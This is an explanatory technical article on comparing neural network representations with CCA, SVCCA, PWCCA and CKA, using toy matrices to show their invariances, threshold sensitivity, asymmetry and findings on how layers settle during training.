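# CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA: measuring how similar the representations of two neural networks are

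## What is compared when two layers are compared

Representational similarity measures are statistical methods for comparing the internal activity of two neural networks, or of two layers in the same network. A researcher gives both the same inputs, records their activity, and computes a number for how alike the two records are. The best-known measures include canonical correlation analysis (CCA), its variants SVCCA and PWCCA, and centered kernel alignment (CKA). CCA is a classical method, much older than deep learning. Machine-learning researchers began using it to compare networks in 2017 and added CKA in 2019.

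In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. Similarity measures address whether such networks detect the same things in an image or reach the same accuracy in different ways. Neuroscientists ask this about pairs of brains and cognitive scientists about pairs of people, and they also usually present both systems with the same stimuli, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) describe in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*.

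### From a network to a matrix

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each a set of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting number is the neuron's activation for a given input.

When a network is given n inputs, the activations of a layer with p neurons form a matrix with n rows and p columns. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the layer's representation. In principle, a neuron could be described by its response to every possible input, but Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) point out in *SVCCA* that nobody can list all of these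 responses, so they use the neuron's responses to a finite dataset. Every similarity score therefore depends on the choice of inputs.

A convolutional layer, the standard kind in image networks, applies each of its filters at every position in the image, and the outputs of one filter make up a channel. Raghu and colleagues give two ways to flatten these outputs into a matrix. One treats each channel as a neuron and each position in each image as a separate input, which makes sense for comparing the same layer in two networks. The other treats every position of every channel as a separate neuron, which also works for different layers but produces very wide matrices. For example, a layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions gives a matrix with 65,536 columns.

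A tiny invented layer, with four images and two neurons, is enough to show most of what follows.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centred | Neuron 2, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| dog | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| car | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| lorry | 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

The right-hand columns come from subtracting each neuron's mean (4 and 2). Researchers centre the columns like this before computing most measures, because a neuron's mean doesn't affect how it distinguishes one input from another, and the constant added in the next layer can absorb it. Without centring, the cosine of the angle between the two columns is 0.78, which makes the neurons look closely related only because all their activations are positive. After centring, the cosine is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is exactly zero here.

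### Why neurons cannot simply be paired off

Comparing two such matrices column by column, neuron 1 against neuron 1, doesn't work because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their outgoing weights, doesn't change what the network computes.

One could instead search for the best pairing of neurons. Li and colleagues used correlation to do this and found near-perfect partners for some neurons, but for others the best available partner correlated at only about 0.3. One reason, they suggest, is that one network might use six filters to cover a family of features, such as faces, where another uses five. One-to-one pairing then leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner, even though the two sets cover the same features. If the layers have different widths, some neurons have no partner.

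A feature may also be spread over many neurons. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Raghu and colleagues found 20 weighted combinations of neurons that preserved more of the network's accuracy than the 100 most relevant individual neurons. They inferred that each combination drew on at least five neurons on average.

How far this holds for current models is disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main role. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) cites evidence that some neurons recur, with consistent meanings, across separately trained language models. But pairing two layers neuron by neuron requires each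 neuron to have a counterpart with the same role in the other network, and evidence that some neurons recur falls far short of showing this for a whole layer.

### Two ways to read the same matrix

The alternative is to compare layers as wholes. The matrix's p columns are vectors in a space with n dimensions, one per input. Raghu and colleagues define the layer as the span of these vectors, which is the set of all their weighted combinations. This definition suits neural networks because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations. They illustrate it with two small networks trained on the same artificial regression task. The two networks' most active neurons look quite different when plotted over the dataset, but the best-aligned directions in the two spans are nearly the same, up to a change of sign.

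Some directions in a span matter more than others. A principal component is a direction in a representation, ranked by how much of the variance across inputs lies along it. The first component has the most variance, and each later one has the most of what remains at right angles to those before it. In the toy layer the neurons are uncorrelated, so each neuron is itself a principal component. The squared centred activations sum to 20 for neuron 1 and 4 for neuron 2, so the first component has five-sixths of the variance. In a real layer each component normally mixes many neurons.

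The same matrix can be read by rows as a set of n points, one per input, and what matters then is how the points lie relative to each other. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, records this as a table of inner products between every pair of inputs. The inner product of two rows is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

| | cat | dog | car | lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 10 | 2 | −4 | −8 |
| dog | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
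| car | −4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| lorry | −8 | −4 | 2 | 10 |

The table has n rows and n columns regardless of how many neurons the layer has, and it doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. The tables for any two layers can therefore be compared entry by entry, even if the layers have different widths.

The two readings are more closely tied than they look. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use a simple identity to connect them. Multiply the Gram matrices of X and Y entry by entry and add everything up. The total equals the sum of squared inner products between every neuron of X and every neuron of Y:

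sum over all entries of (XXᵀ) × (YYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

where ‖·‖² means the sum of the squared entries. For the toy layer compared with itself, the squared entries of the table add up to 416, and the neurons give 20² + 4² = 416. Comparing how two layers arrange the inputs therefore amounts to comparing all their neurons with all the others, with no pairing.

The Gram matrix contains the span and also the variance along each principal component, which the span alone does not include. Much of the later disagreement comes from this difference.

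### Which changes should leave the score alone

An invariance of a measure is a change to a representation that leaves the score the same. Three kinds of change matter most here.

An invertible linear transformation replaces each neuron with a weighted combination of all the neurons, and a second transformation can reverse it. One example is multiplying neuron 2 of the toy layer by ten. The span does not change, and the next layer can cancel the effect by dividing its weights on that neuron by ten. But the Gram matrix changes drastically. The entry for cat and dog falls from 2 to −97 and the entry for cat and lorry rises from −8 to 91, so the lorry replaces the dog as the input most similar to the cat.

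This happens in trained networks too. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix after the hidden layer of a small digit-recognition network and put its inverse into the final classifier. The predictions stayed the same on every test image, but the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an overlap of 0.72 (neighbours on both lists divided by neighbours on either). Cain describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, but it corresponds to about one or two replacements per list of ten, which is still a lot given that the output didn't change.

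Raghu and colleagues wanted a measure to disregard such transformations because the next layer can undo them. Kornblith and colleagues thought this far too permissive. Their practical objection was that when a layer is wide enough to have as many independent neurons as there are inputs, its span fills the whole space, so a measure with this invariance must give every such layer the same score. In the four-image example, centring leaves a space of three dimensions, so any three independent neurons fill it, whatever they respond to.

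Their deeper objection is that the variances carry information. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, fits high-variance directions first, at least in the linear case, where the mathematics is clear. Networks trained from different starting weights also develop similar large principal components, which suggests that scale is meaningful. One could add that even if the next layer can undo a transformation, training might not have been able to produce the transformed layer. A nonlinear function sits between the weights and the activations, so a matrix applied to the activations generally cannot be absorbed into the earlier weights.

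Orthogonal transformations are a narrower class, consisting of rotations and reflections, with reordering of the neurons as a special case. Replacing the two toy neurons with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, changes the cat's activations from (3, 1) to about (2.83, 1.41) and the dog's from (1, −1) to about (0, 1.41). Their inner product is still 2, and every other entry of the Gram matrix is also unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues argue for invariance to orthogonal transformations because it allows for arbitrary neuron order while preserving the distances between inputs. This invariance is a drawback when individual axes have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word representations built so that one axis runs from "bright" to "dark", which a rotation would scramble.

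Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. Doubling the toy layer's activations multiplies every Gram entry by four and leaves their proportions unchanged. Few people object to ignoring this kind of scaling. Ignoring a separate rescaling of each neuron as well is a large further step. Any invertible linear transformation can be broken down into a rotation, a separate rescaling of each axis and another rotation, so a measure unaffected by rotations and separate rescalings is unaffected by every invertible linear transformation.

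The measures differ in which of these invariances they have. CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation, while CKA does so only after orthogonal transformations and isotropic scaling.

### Likeness inside and likeness in behaviour

Cain's experiment also separates two kinds of similarity. Representational similarity is likeness in the activations inside networks. Functional similarity is likeness in what networks do, such as their predictions or their errors. Outputs can be compared directly because their columns have fixed meanings, so the "cat" column means cat in both networks. Klabunde and colleagues warn against using representational measures on outputs for this reason. A measure unaffected by column order would find a perfect match between a correct classifier and one that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

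Two networks that behave alike may still have different representations. If they behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved for two-layer linear networks that one function can arise from many hidden representations, and that one hidden representation can produce many functions, depending on the output layer.

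### Two toy pairs

Two invented pairs of layers make the choice of invariance concrete, and each measure can be tried on them.

Pair A is built from two uncorrelated patterns of response across a set of photographs, each centred and with variance 1. One separates animals from vehicles and the other separates day from night. In layer X, the first neuron carries the animal–vehicle pattern scaled to variance 100, and the second carries the day–night pattern with variance 1. In layer Y, the variances are swapped. The two layers have identical spans, and the next layer could read either distinction from either one. But the photographs are arranged differently. In X, a cat at noon lies close to a cat at midnight, while in Y it lies close to a car at noon. Dividing X's first neuron by ten and multiplying its second by ten turns X into Y.

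For pair B, X and Y have ten uncorrelated directions each, one with variance 100 and nine with variance 1. The large direction is the same in both and again separates animals from vehicles. The nine small directions of X are uncorrelated with all nine of Y. The layers therefore share one direction in ten, but that direction accounts for 100 of the 109 units of variance in each, about 92%. No linear transformation turns one layer into the other. Kornblith and colleagues' complaint applies here, because a measure that ignores all invertible linear transformations must give pair B the same score as a pair whose one shared direction was among the small ones.

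## Canonical correlation analysis and SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the subspaces spanned by two layers' neuron activations. It finds one weighted combination of neurons from each layer so that the two combinations correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then finds more pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the smaller layer has no directions left. Researchers usually average the resulting correlations into a single score.

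### How CCA finds the correlations

Let X and Y be the centred representations of two layers, with p₁ and p₂ neurons, on the same n inputs. Choose a weight for each neuron of X and write the weights as a vector w. The product Xw is then a new pattern of responses, with one number per input. A vector v does the same for Y. The correlation between the two patterns depends only on three tables of covariances. C_X = XᵀX/n covers pairs of neurons within X, C_Y = YᵀY/n covers pairs within Y, and C_XY = XᵀY/n covers pairs with one neuron from each layer. The correlation is

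ρ = wᵀC_XY v / √(wᵀC_X w × vᵀC_Y v)

The neurons within a layer usually correlate with each other, so the best weight for one depends on the weights of the rest. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, find the best weights in two steps.

They start with whitening, which replaces a layer's neurons with combinations that are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. Multiplying X by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix, C_X^(−1/2), does this. Substituting w = C_X^(−1/2)a and v = C_Y^(−1/2)b turns the correlation into

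ρ = aᵀMb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where M = C_X^(−1/2) C_XY C_Y^(−1/2)

All the covariances are now inside M, and the denominator contains only the lengths of a and b.

The next step is a singular value decomposition, M = UΛVᵀ, which factors M into a rotation, a scaling of each axis, and another rotation. The scaling factors are the singular values, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ λ₃ and so on. Rotations don't change lengths, so if a and b have length 1, they still do in the rotated coordinates, where their correlation is λ₁a₁b₁ + λ₂a₂b₂ + … This sum can't exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when a and b both lie along the first axis. The largest possible correlation is therefore λ₁, the next is λ₂, and so on. These are the canonical correlations. Each lies between 0 and 1, and they are the cosines of the angles between the two spans.

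X is the four-image layer from the previous section. Y is a second invented layer, also centred. It has one neuron that separates the cat from the car and another that separates the dog from the lorry.

| Image | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| car | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| lorry | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The neurons within each layer are uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them, and M contains the ordinary correlations between the neurons of X and those of Y. X's first neuron correlates at 0.63 with both neurons of Y. X's second neuron correlates at 0.71 with Y's first and −0.71 with Y's second. No neuron closely matches one in the other layer, but the singular values of M are 1 and 0.89. Subtracting Y's second neuron from its first gives (2, −2, −2, 2), which is twice X's second neuron. Adding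 them gives (2, 2, −2, −2), which correlates at 0.89 with X's first.

The perfect correlation here was guaranteed, because centring leaves three dimensions, and two planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line. A high CCA coefficient is evidence of similarity only when there are many more inputs than neurons.

### From a list of correlations to one score

Kornblith and colleagues consider two summaries of the canonical correlations: the mean, which Raghu and colleagues also use, and the mean of the squares. In the four-image example, the mean is 0.95 and the mean square is 0.90.

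If X is the narrower layer, the mean square is the fraction of the variance in whitened X that linear regression on the neurons of Y explains. In the example, Y explains 90% of it. Squaring also shrinks weak correlations a lot, so ten coefficients of 0.3 have a mean of 0.3 but a mean square of 0.09.

Both summaries divide by the number of neurons in the narrower layer, so if a 50-neuron layer lies inside the span of a 200-neuron layer, the score is 1 regardless of what the wider layer represents in its other 150 dimensions.

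### Why invertible linear transformations don't matter

CCA gives the same correlations if X is replaced with XA, where A is any invertible matrix. Any pattern Xw that the old neurons can produce as a weighted combination can also be produced by the new ones, with weights A⁻¹w, and the new neurons produce no additional patterns. Since CCA scores the patterns and not the weights, the correlations don't change. Adding a constant to a neuron doesn't change them either, because centring removes it.

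Kornblith and colleagues give the matrix version of this argument. Whitening X and whitening XA produce two sets of uncorrelated, equal-variance columns with the same span, and two such sets can differ only by a rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting the columns changes U in the decomposition of M but not the singular values.

The two layers in toy pair A have the same span, so both canonical correlations are 1, and the CCA score is also 1. In pair B, the layers share one direction out of ten, so one canonical correlation is 1 and the other nine are 0, with a mean of 0.1. The shared direction has most of the variance in both layers, but this doesn't affect the score because whitening gives every direction equal variance before the comparison.

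Whitening also makes CCA sensitive to noise. It scales every direction to the same variance, including those that had almost none and may contain only rounding error or small random fluctuations. Kornblith and colleagues point out that CCA is sensitive to small perturbations when a layer's largest and smallest directions differ greatly in scale, as they do in most trained networks.

### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues responded by removing the small directions first. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), works as follows.

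1. Centre both representations and find the principal components of each with a singular value decomposition.
2. In each layer, keep the largest components, as few as will account for 99% of the variance, and discard the rest.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain.
4. Average the correlations.

The SVCCA paper justifies the added SVD step with a hypothetical example. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 carry other useful information. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures everything useful in B but only a quarter of what is useful in C. The SVD step would cut B to 50 dimensions and leave C at 200.

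This is right about the dimensions, but the final score would still be the same in both cases. A is the smaller layer in each comparison, so the average is 1 both times, and only the number of retained components differs. Discarding noise improves the score more when both layers contain it. Two versions of B with the same 50 useful dimensions but unrelated noise would get 0.25 from CCA and 1 from SVCCA.

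Raghu and colleagues' formula for the average is ambiguous. It divides by the size of the smaller layer, which could mean its original number of neurons or the number of components kept. Under the first reading, a 512-neuron layer that kept 100 components would score only about 0.2 against itself. Kornblith and colleagues sensibly divide by the number of components kept, and the scores below are calculated the same way.

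### The threshold decides the answer

In each layer of pair A, the large direction has 100 of the 101 units of variance, or 99.01%, which is just above the 99% threshold, so SVCCA discards the other direction. This leaves one layer with only the animal–vehicle pattern and the other with only the day–night pattern. These patterns are uncorrelated, so the score falls from 1 to 0. In pair B, SVCCA keeps the large direction and eight of the nine small ones to reach 99%, and the score rises slightly, from 0.1 to 0.11.

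Other thresholds give very different results.

| Variance kept | Pair A: directions kept | Pair A: score | Pair B: directions kept | Pair B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 99.5% | 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100% (plain CCA) | 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.1 |

With a 90% threshold, pair B scores 1 and pair A scores 0, but with a 99.5% threshold, pair A scores 1 and pair B scores close to 0. The choice of threshold therefore determines which pair appears more similar. A small change in variance can also change the score sharply. If the large variance in pair A were 98 instead of 100, it would account for 98.99% of the total, SVCCA would keep both directions at the standard threshold, and the score would be 1.

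The main text of *SVCCA* describes the 99% as a share of variance, but the appendix gives a rule that adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations. Under the appendix's rule, the large direction in pair A accounts for only 10/11 of the total, or 91%, so both directions are kept and the score is 1. When comparing SVCCA scores across papers, it is worth checking which rule the code used.

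Pair A also shows that SVCCA lacks the invariance to invertible transformations that attracted Raghu and colleagues to CCA. Such a transformation turns one layer of the pair into the other, yet the SVCCA score is 0. According to Kornblith and colleagues, SVCCA is invariant to an invertible transformation only if the retained subspace stays the same.

The toy pairs are extreme. A real layer has hundreds of components whose variances tail off gradually, so moving the threshold usually adds or removes only a few directions. But the effect also occurs in real networks. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, so plain CCA between a layer's output before and after it would be exactly 1. Raghu and colleagues found SVCCA scores slightly below 1, which they explain by the rescaling changing which directions make up the 99%.

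The threshold is based on the assumption that low-variance directions are noise, which is often true. In pair A, though, the discarded direction in one layer encodes the distinction between day and night, which the next layer could still use.

### Convolutional layers and the Fourier shortcut

The two ways of flattening a convolutional layer, described earlier, lead to very different calculations. For the layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 positions, treating each channel as a neuron gives a covariance matrix of only 64 × 64. This approach assumes that each position corresponds to the same patch of the image in both representations.

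Different layers have no such correspondence, so comparing them requires the wider matrix. This matrix has more columns than CIFAR-10 has images (60,000), and its covariance matrix has about 4.3 billion entries.

Raghu and colleagues shrank the calculation by using a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a channel as a sum of waves of different spatial frequencies instead of a grid of values. They proved that if the dataset includes every shifted copy of every image, and if the convolutions wrap around at the image's edges, then different frequencies are uncorrelated, even across channels. The covariance table then splits into 1,024 separate blocks of 64 × 64, with about 4 million entries in total. The canonical correlations don't change, because the Fourier transform is a kind of rotation.

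Real datasets don't contain every shifted copy. Raghu and colleagues examined one channel of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that the covariances between different frequencies were close to zero even without the added copies.

### What SVCCA showed about trained networks

An early use of SVCCA was to measure how many directions in a layer a network needs. Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and used SVCCA to rank the directions that a given layer shared across the two networks. They then projected the layer's output onto the top few directions and ran the rest of the network without retraining. In a layer of 512 neurons, the top 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. When they kept individual neurons instead, they needed far more than 25 to do as well,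 whether they chose the neurons at random or took the most active ones.

This experiment tests function as well as geometry, because it measures accuracy after an intervention. The directions on which the two networks agree carry most of the information that the later layers use. It's less clear that CCA is needed to find them, because the experiment compared them only with sets of individual neurons. The layer's own top principal components might have done just as well. The small number of directions is also less surprising for a layer near the output of a ten-class network, which only has to produce ten scores.

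The same idea can be used to compress a network, because projecting onto k directions lets two thin weight matrices replace one large one. Raghu and colleagues compressed five consecutive layers at the top of a CIFAR-10 network to 35% of their original size with little loss of accuracy. The best directions for compression came from comparing each layer with the network's own outputs rather than with a second network.

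The SVCCA paper also uses CCA to trace where in a network information about a class appears. It compares each layer of a residual network (ResNet), which has shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, with the logits of five classes. A class's logit is the raw score that the network assigns to it. The network was trained on ImageNet, and the classes were fire trucks and two pairs of similar-looking dog breeds. Similarity to the fire-truck logit rose in earlier layers than similarity to the dog logits, and the curves for the two breeds in each pair almost coincided.

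A logit is a single column, so CCA reduces here to ordinary linear regression, and the score is the correlation between the logit and its best linear prediction from the layer. The result therefore means that a linear readout can predict the fire-truck logit from earlier layers than the husky logit. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only five hand-picked classes in one network.

### Do the lower layers settle first?

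The most influential finding was that layers near the input approached their final representations first during training and higher layers followed, although the very top layers were an exception. Raghu and colleagues saved a convolutional network and a ResNet at several points during training on CIFAR-10, and used SVCCA to compare every layer at each point with every layer of the finished network. They saw the same pattern in a stacked LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time, and Morcos and colleagues also found it in recurrent networks of this kind.

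Several later studies of image networks found the same pattern using other methods. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* reports that shallower layers tend to converge faster and attributes this to flatter minima, which make the gradients for those layers more stable. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tracked the mutual information between layers and found that the shallow layers converged first, followed by the deeper ones.

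The explanation for this observation is less settled. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) lists several possibilities that partly contradict each other: shallow layers might quickly reach a good state, stay close to their random starting point, or stop changing because the gradients that reach them have become too small. All of these would produce the same plot, because a layer that hardly moves is similar to its final state from the beginning.

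With CCA, there is another reason to suspect that some of the first layer's apparent head start comes from the measure. A filter in a typical first convolutional layer takes as input a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. If the layer has at least 27 independent filters, then before the nonlinear function is applied, its outputs span every weighted combination of those 27 numbers, whatever the filters' weights. Plain CCA would therefore give the layer a score of 1 against its trained version before training started. The nonlinear function and the 99% threshold both keep this result from holding exactly.

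In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together, for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They used CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs. The ResNet's layers changed at different times, while the vision transformer's layers changed in step with each other. So deep image networks don't always learn in a strict bottom-up order.

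The first layer of their ResNet stayed very similar to its random initial state throughout training. With the optimiser Adam, it first moved away from that state, then drifted back once the network fitted its training data perfectly. The drift back didn't occur with plain stochastic gradient descent, in the vision transformer, or in narrow networks. It also disappeared when Sharon and Dar effectively switched off Adam's adaptive rescaling of gradients. When they trained a linear classifier on the layer at each epoch and compared the classifiers' decisions, they again saw a return towards the random state, but a temporary one. Similarity to the final representation is therefore an unreliable measure, because the first layer's final representation depends on when training stops.

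Results for language models are mixed as well. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, trained a two-layer LSTM on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia text and found that the lower layer settled slightly after the upper one. They suggest that their much larger dataset explains the difference from the 2017 result. Two of their models that differed only in their starting weights never had an SVCCA score above about 0.64, which gives a sense of how high scores go in practice.

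They then compared the language model with networks trained to label words, and found that a single layer learned some kinds of information before others. Similarity to a network that labelled parts of speech was high and levelled off early, while similarity to one that identified the article's topic was low and levelled off last. The topic similarity also stayed below the similarity to a control network trained on shuffled topic labels.

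The clearest support from more recent models comes from *Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024). It used CKA to compare each layer with its state at the last checkpoint in five sizes of Pythia, a family of transformer language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Earlier layers converged faster at every size, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But the order mattered less in the largest model, because nearly all its layers resembled their final state within the first 20% of training. At that point its average CKA score was 0.7 to 0.8, against about 0.5 for the two smallest models. *Layer by Layer* (2025) measured entropy and curvature in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and likewise found that the earliest layers changed little after an initial phase. The largest changes were in the middle of the network, not at the top.

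*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) appears to find the opposite. In small transformers trained on tasks such as sorting and addition, the representations collapsed to a few dimensions early in training and then recovered. The collapse was strongest in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and model, which Billa takes as evidence against features building from the bottom up. However, Billa measured the effective number of dimensions in a layer, not its distance from its final state, so the upper layers could easily change first and most but still settle last.

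Together, these studies suggest that early layers tend to settle sooner than later ones, with some exceptions. They don't show that early layers finish learning before later ones begin.

### Freeze Training

The distinction matters for Freeze Training, the training method that Raghu and colleagues built on their finding. The lower layers stop updating one after another while the upper layers continue. The schedule was linear, so in a ten-layer network, layer 1 would stop after a tenth of the training time, layer 2 after two tenths, and so on. If all ten layers need the same amount of computation, this removes 45% of the work of computing gradients and updating weights, although every input still has to pass forward through the whole network.

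The SVCCA paper tested freezing lower layers during training on a convolutional network and a ResNet with CIFAR-10, averaging over ten runs and freezing whole blocks at a time in the ResNet. Accuracy on new images didn't fall and seemed to improve slightly. This is better evidence than the similarity plots alone, because freezing the lower layers should have hurt accuracy if they still had something important to learn.

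However, this evidence comes from two small networks on an easy dataset. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why freezing could do harm elsewhere. In its mathematical model of joint training, features that emerge in later layers change the learning signal that reaches earlier ones, which can make a previously undetectable low-level feature learnable. Freezing a layer that has stopped changing could therefore prevent it from learning more once the layers above it improve. The risk seems greatest in networks like the vision transformer that Sharon and Dar studied, where a linear schedule would freeze the lower layers while they were still changing along with the rest.

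## Projection-weighted CCA

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a variant of CCA that takes a weighted average of the canonical correlations, with each weight based on how much of a layer's activations the corresponding direction accounts for. It keeps every canonical direction, whereas SVCCA discards a layer's low-variance directions before the comparison. Morcos and colleagues introduced PWCCA in 2018, a year after SVCCA.

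### Directions that don't settle

A plain average treats every canonical direction as equally important to the layer. Morcos and colleagues came to doubt this after training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and LSTMs on two standard text collections. At many points in training, they used CCA to compare a layer's current state with its final state. Performance levelled off well before training ended, but many of the correlations kept changing. They concluded that the directions still changing were probably noise the networks didn't need.

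They then tested whether directions that stabilized early in training remained stable. They ran CCA between a layer early in training and the same layer halfway through, and picked the 100 directions with the highest correlations and the 100 with the lowest. Then they compared each set with the layer at other points in training. The top 100 remained stable, while the bottom 100 quickly became uncorrelated with the layer.

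This is good evidence that a layer has a stable part and an unstable part, and that a plain average mixes them. It is weaker evidence that the unstable part is useless, because the test didn't involve deleting those directions and measuring accuracy. A network could rely on information that keeps moving between directions, as long as the next layer's weights change to match.

### How the weights work

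The weights depend on the size of the projections, not on stability. Morcos and colleagues assume that directions accounting for more of the activations matter more. The calculation for layers X and Y is as follows.

1. Run CCA. For each correlation ρᵢ, compute the canonical variable hᵢ = Xwᵢ, which is the pattern of responses that the i-th set of weights produces from X's neurons.
2. Orthonormalise the canonical variables, so that each has length 1 and all are at right angles. In exact arithmetic they are already at right angles, but rounding errors build up. The Gram–Schmidt procedure removes these errors by subtracting from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones.
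3. Take the inner product of hᵢ with each neuron xⱼ of X, ignore the signs, and add up the results: α̃ᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|.
4. Divide each total by the sum of all the totals, so that the weights αᵢ add up to 1.
5. The score is Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ.

Morcos and colleagues usually report 1 minus this score and call it the CCA distance, so a smaller number means more similar layers.

In the four-image example from the previous section, X's second neuron has a perfect match in Y, and its first neuron has a match with correlation 0.89. The canonical variables lie along these two neurons, whose lengths are 2 and √20, or about 4.47. The weights are therefore 0.31 for the perfect match and 0.69 for the other, and the score is 0.93, compared with 0.95 for the plain average.

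Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial layers with 200 neurons and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the neurons carried a signal that both layers shared, up to a rotation, and the rest carried unrelated noise. As the proportion of signal fell, the plain average increasingly underestimated what the layers shared. PWCCA was much steadier, and SVCCA was in between. But they made the noise smaller than the signal, so the test relied on the same assumption as PWCCA's weighting. They defended this choice by noting that engineers can often remove a network's smallest weights without much harm.

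### The order of the layers matters

PWCCA is asymmetric because its weights come only from the first of the two layers compared. If Y comes first in the four-image example, both directions get a weight of 0.5 and the score is 0.95 instead of 0.93.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose two layers share one direction, which has variance 100 in X and variance 1 in Y. Each layer also has one unshared direction, with variance 1 in X and 100 in Y. If the neurons lie along these directions, the weights are proportional to the standard deviations, so the score is 10/11 (0.91) with X first and 1/11 (0.09) with Y first. Both scores are reasonable, because each measures how much of the first layer's activity has a match in the second. Kornblith and colleagues add the two scores when they need a symmetric measure.

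### Rotating the neurons changes the score

Toy pair A scores 1.0. Both of its canonical correlations are 1, so the weights make no difference.

For pair B, suppose that each neuron of X lies along one of the layer's ten directions, and that the canonical variables do too. Up to a common factor, the large shared direction then gets a total of 10 and each of the nine small ones gets 1, so the score is 10/19, or about 0.53. This is well above CCA's 0.1 but well below 0.92, the shared direction's fraction of the variance.

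The assumption about the axes is needed because a sum of absolute values depends on how a direction is spread over the neurons. If a direction lies along one neuron, the sum is the standard deviation along that direction. If it is spread evenly over two neurons, each of the two inner products is smaller by a factor of √2, so the sum is √2 times larger.

| Version of pair B | Total for the shared direction | Total for the other nine | Score |
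|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and canonical variables along the axes | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| Large neuron and one small neuron of X rotated by 45° | 14.1 | 9.4 | 0.60 |
| Neurons along the axes, eight of the small canonical variables mixed evenly | 10 | 23.6 | 0.30 |

The 45° rotation leaves every distance between inputs unchanged, yet it raises the score from 0.53 to 0.60.

In the last row, neither layer has changed. The nine unshared directions all have a correlation of zero, so any set of nine perpendicular directions in the space they span is an equally valid CCA solution, and the result depends on which set the software returns. Exact ties are rare in real data, but when many correlations are weak and nearly equal, sampling noise largely determines the directions, which are usually mixtures. A random mixture of all nine gives a score of about 0.31, so 0.53 is probably higher than someone would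 get in practice.

PWCCA also lacks CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations. Dividing the large neuron of X by ten makes all the weights in pair B equal, which brings the score back down to 0.1. Weighting by size is meant to have this effect, whereas the sensitivity to rotation is a side effect of using absolute values. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues also lists PWCCA as sensitive to the order of the neurons, but this seems mistaken, since reordering the terms of a sum doesn't change the total.

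### The link to linear regression

Squaring both the inner products and the correlations removes the sensitivity to rotation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if X is also no wider than Y, the weighted average becomes the R² of a linear regression, the fraction of the variance in X's neurons that Y's neurons can predict.

This is because the squared inner products of a canonical variable with all the neurons sum to the variance of X along it (again up to a common factor), however the neurons are rotated. Y can predict a fraction ρᵢ² of that variance. For pair B, the result is 100/109, or 0.92, and mixing the nine small directions no longer matters because their squared totals always sum to 9.

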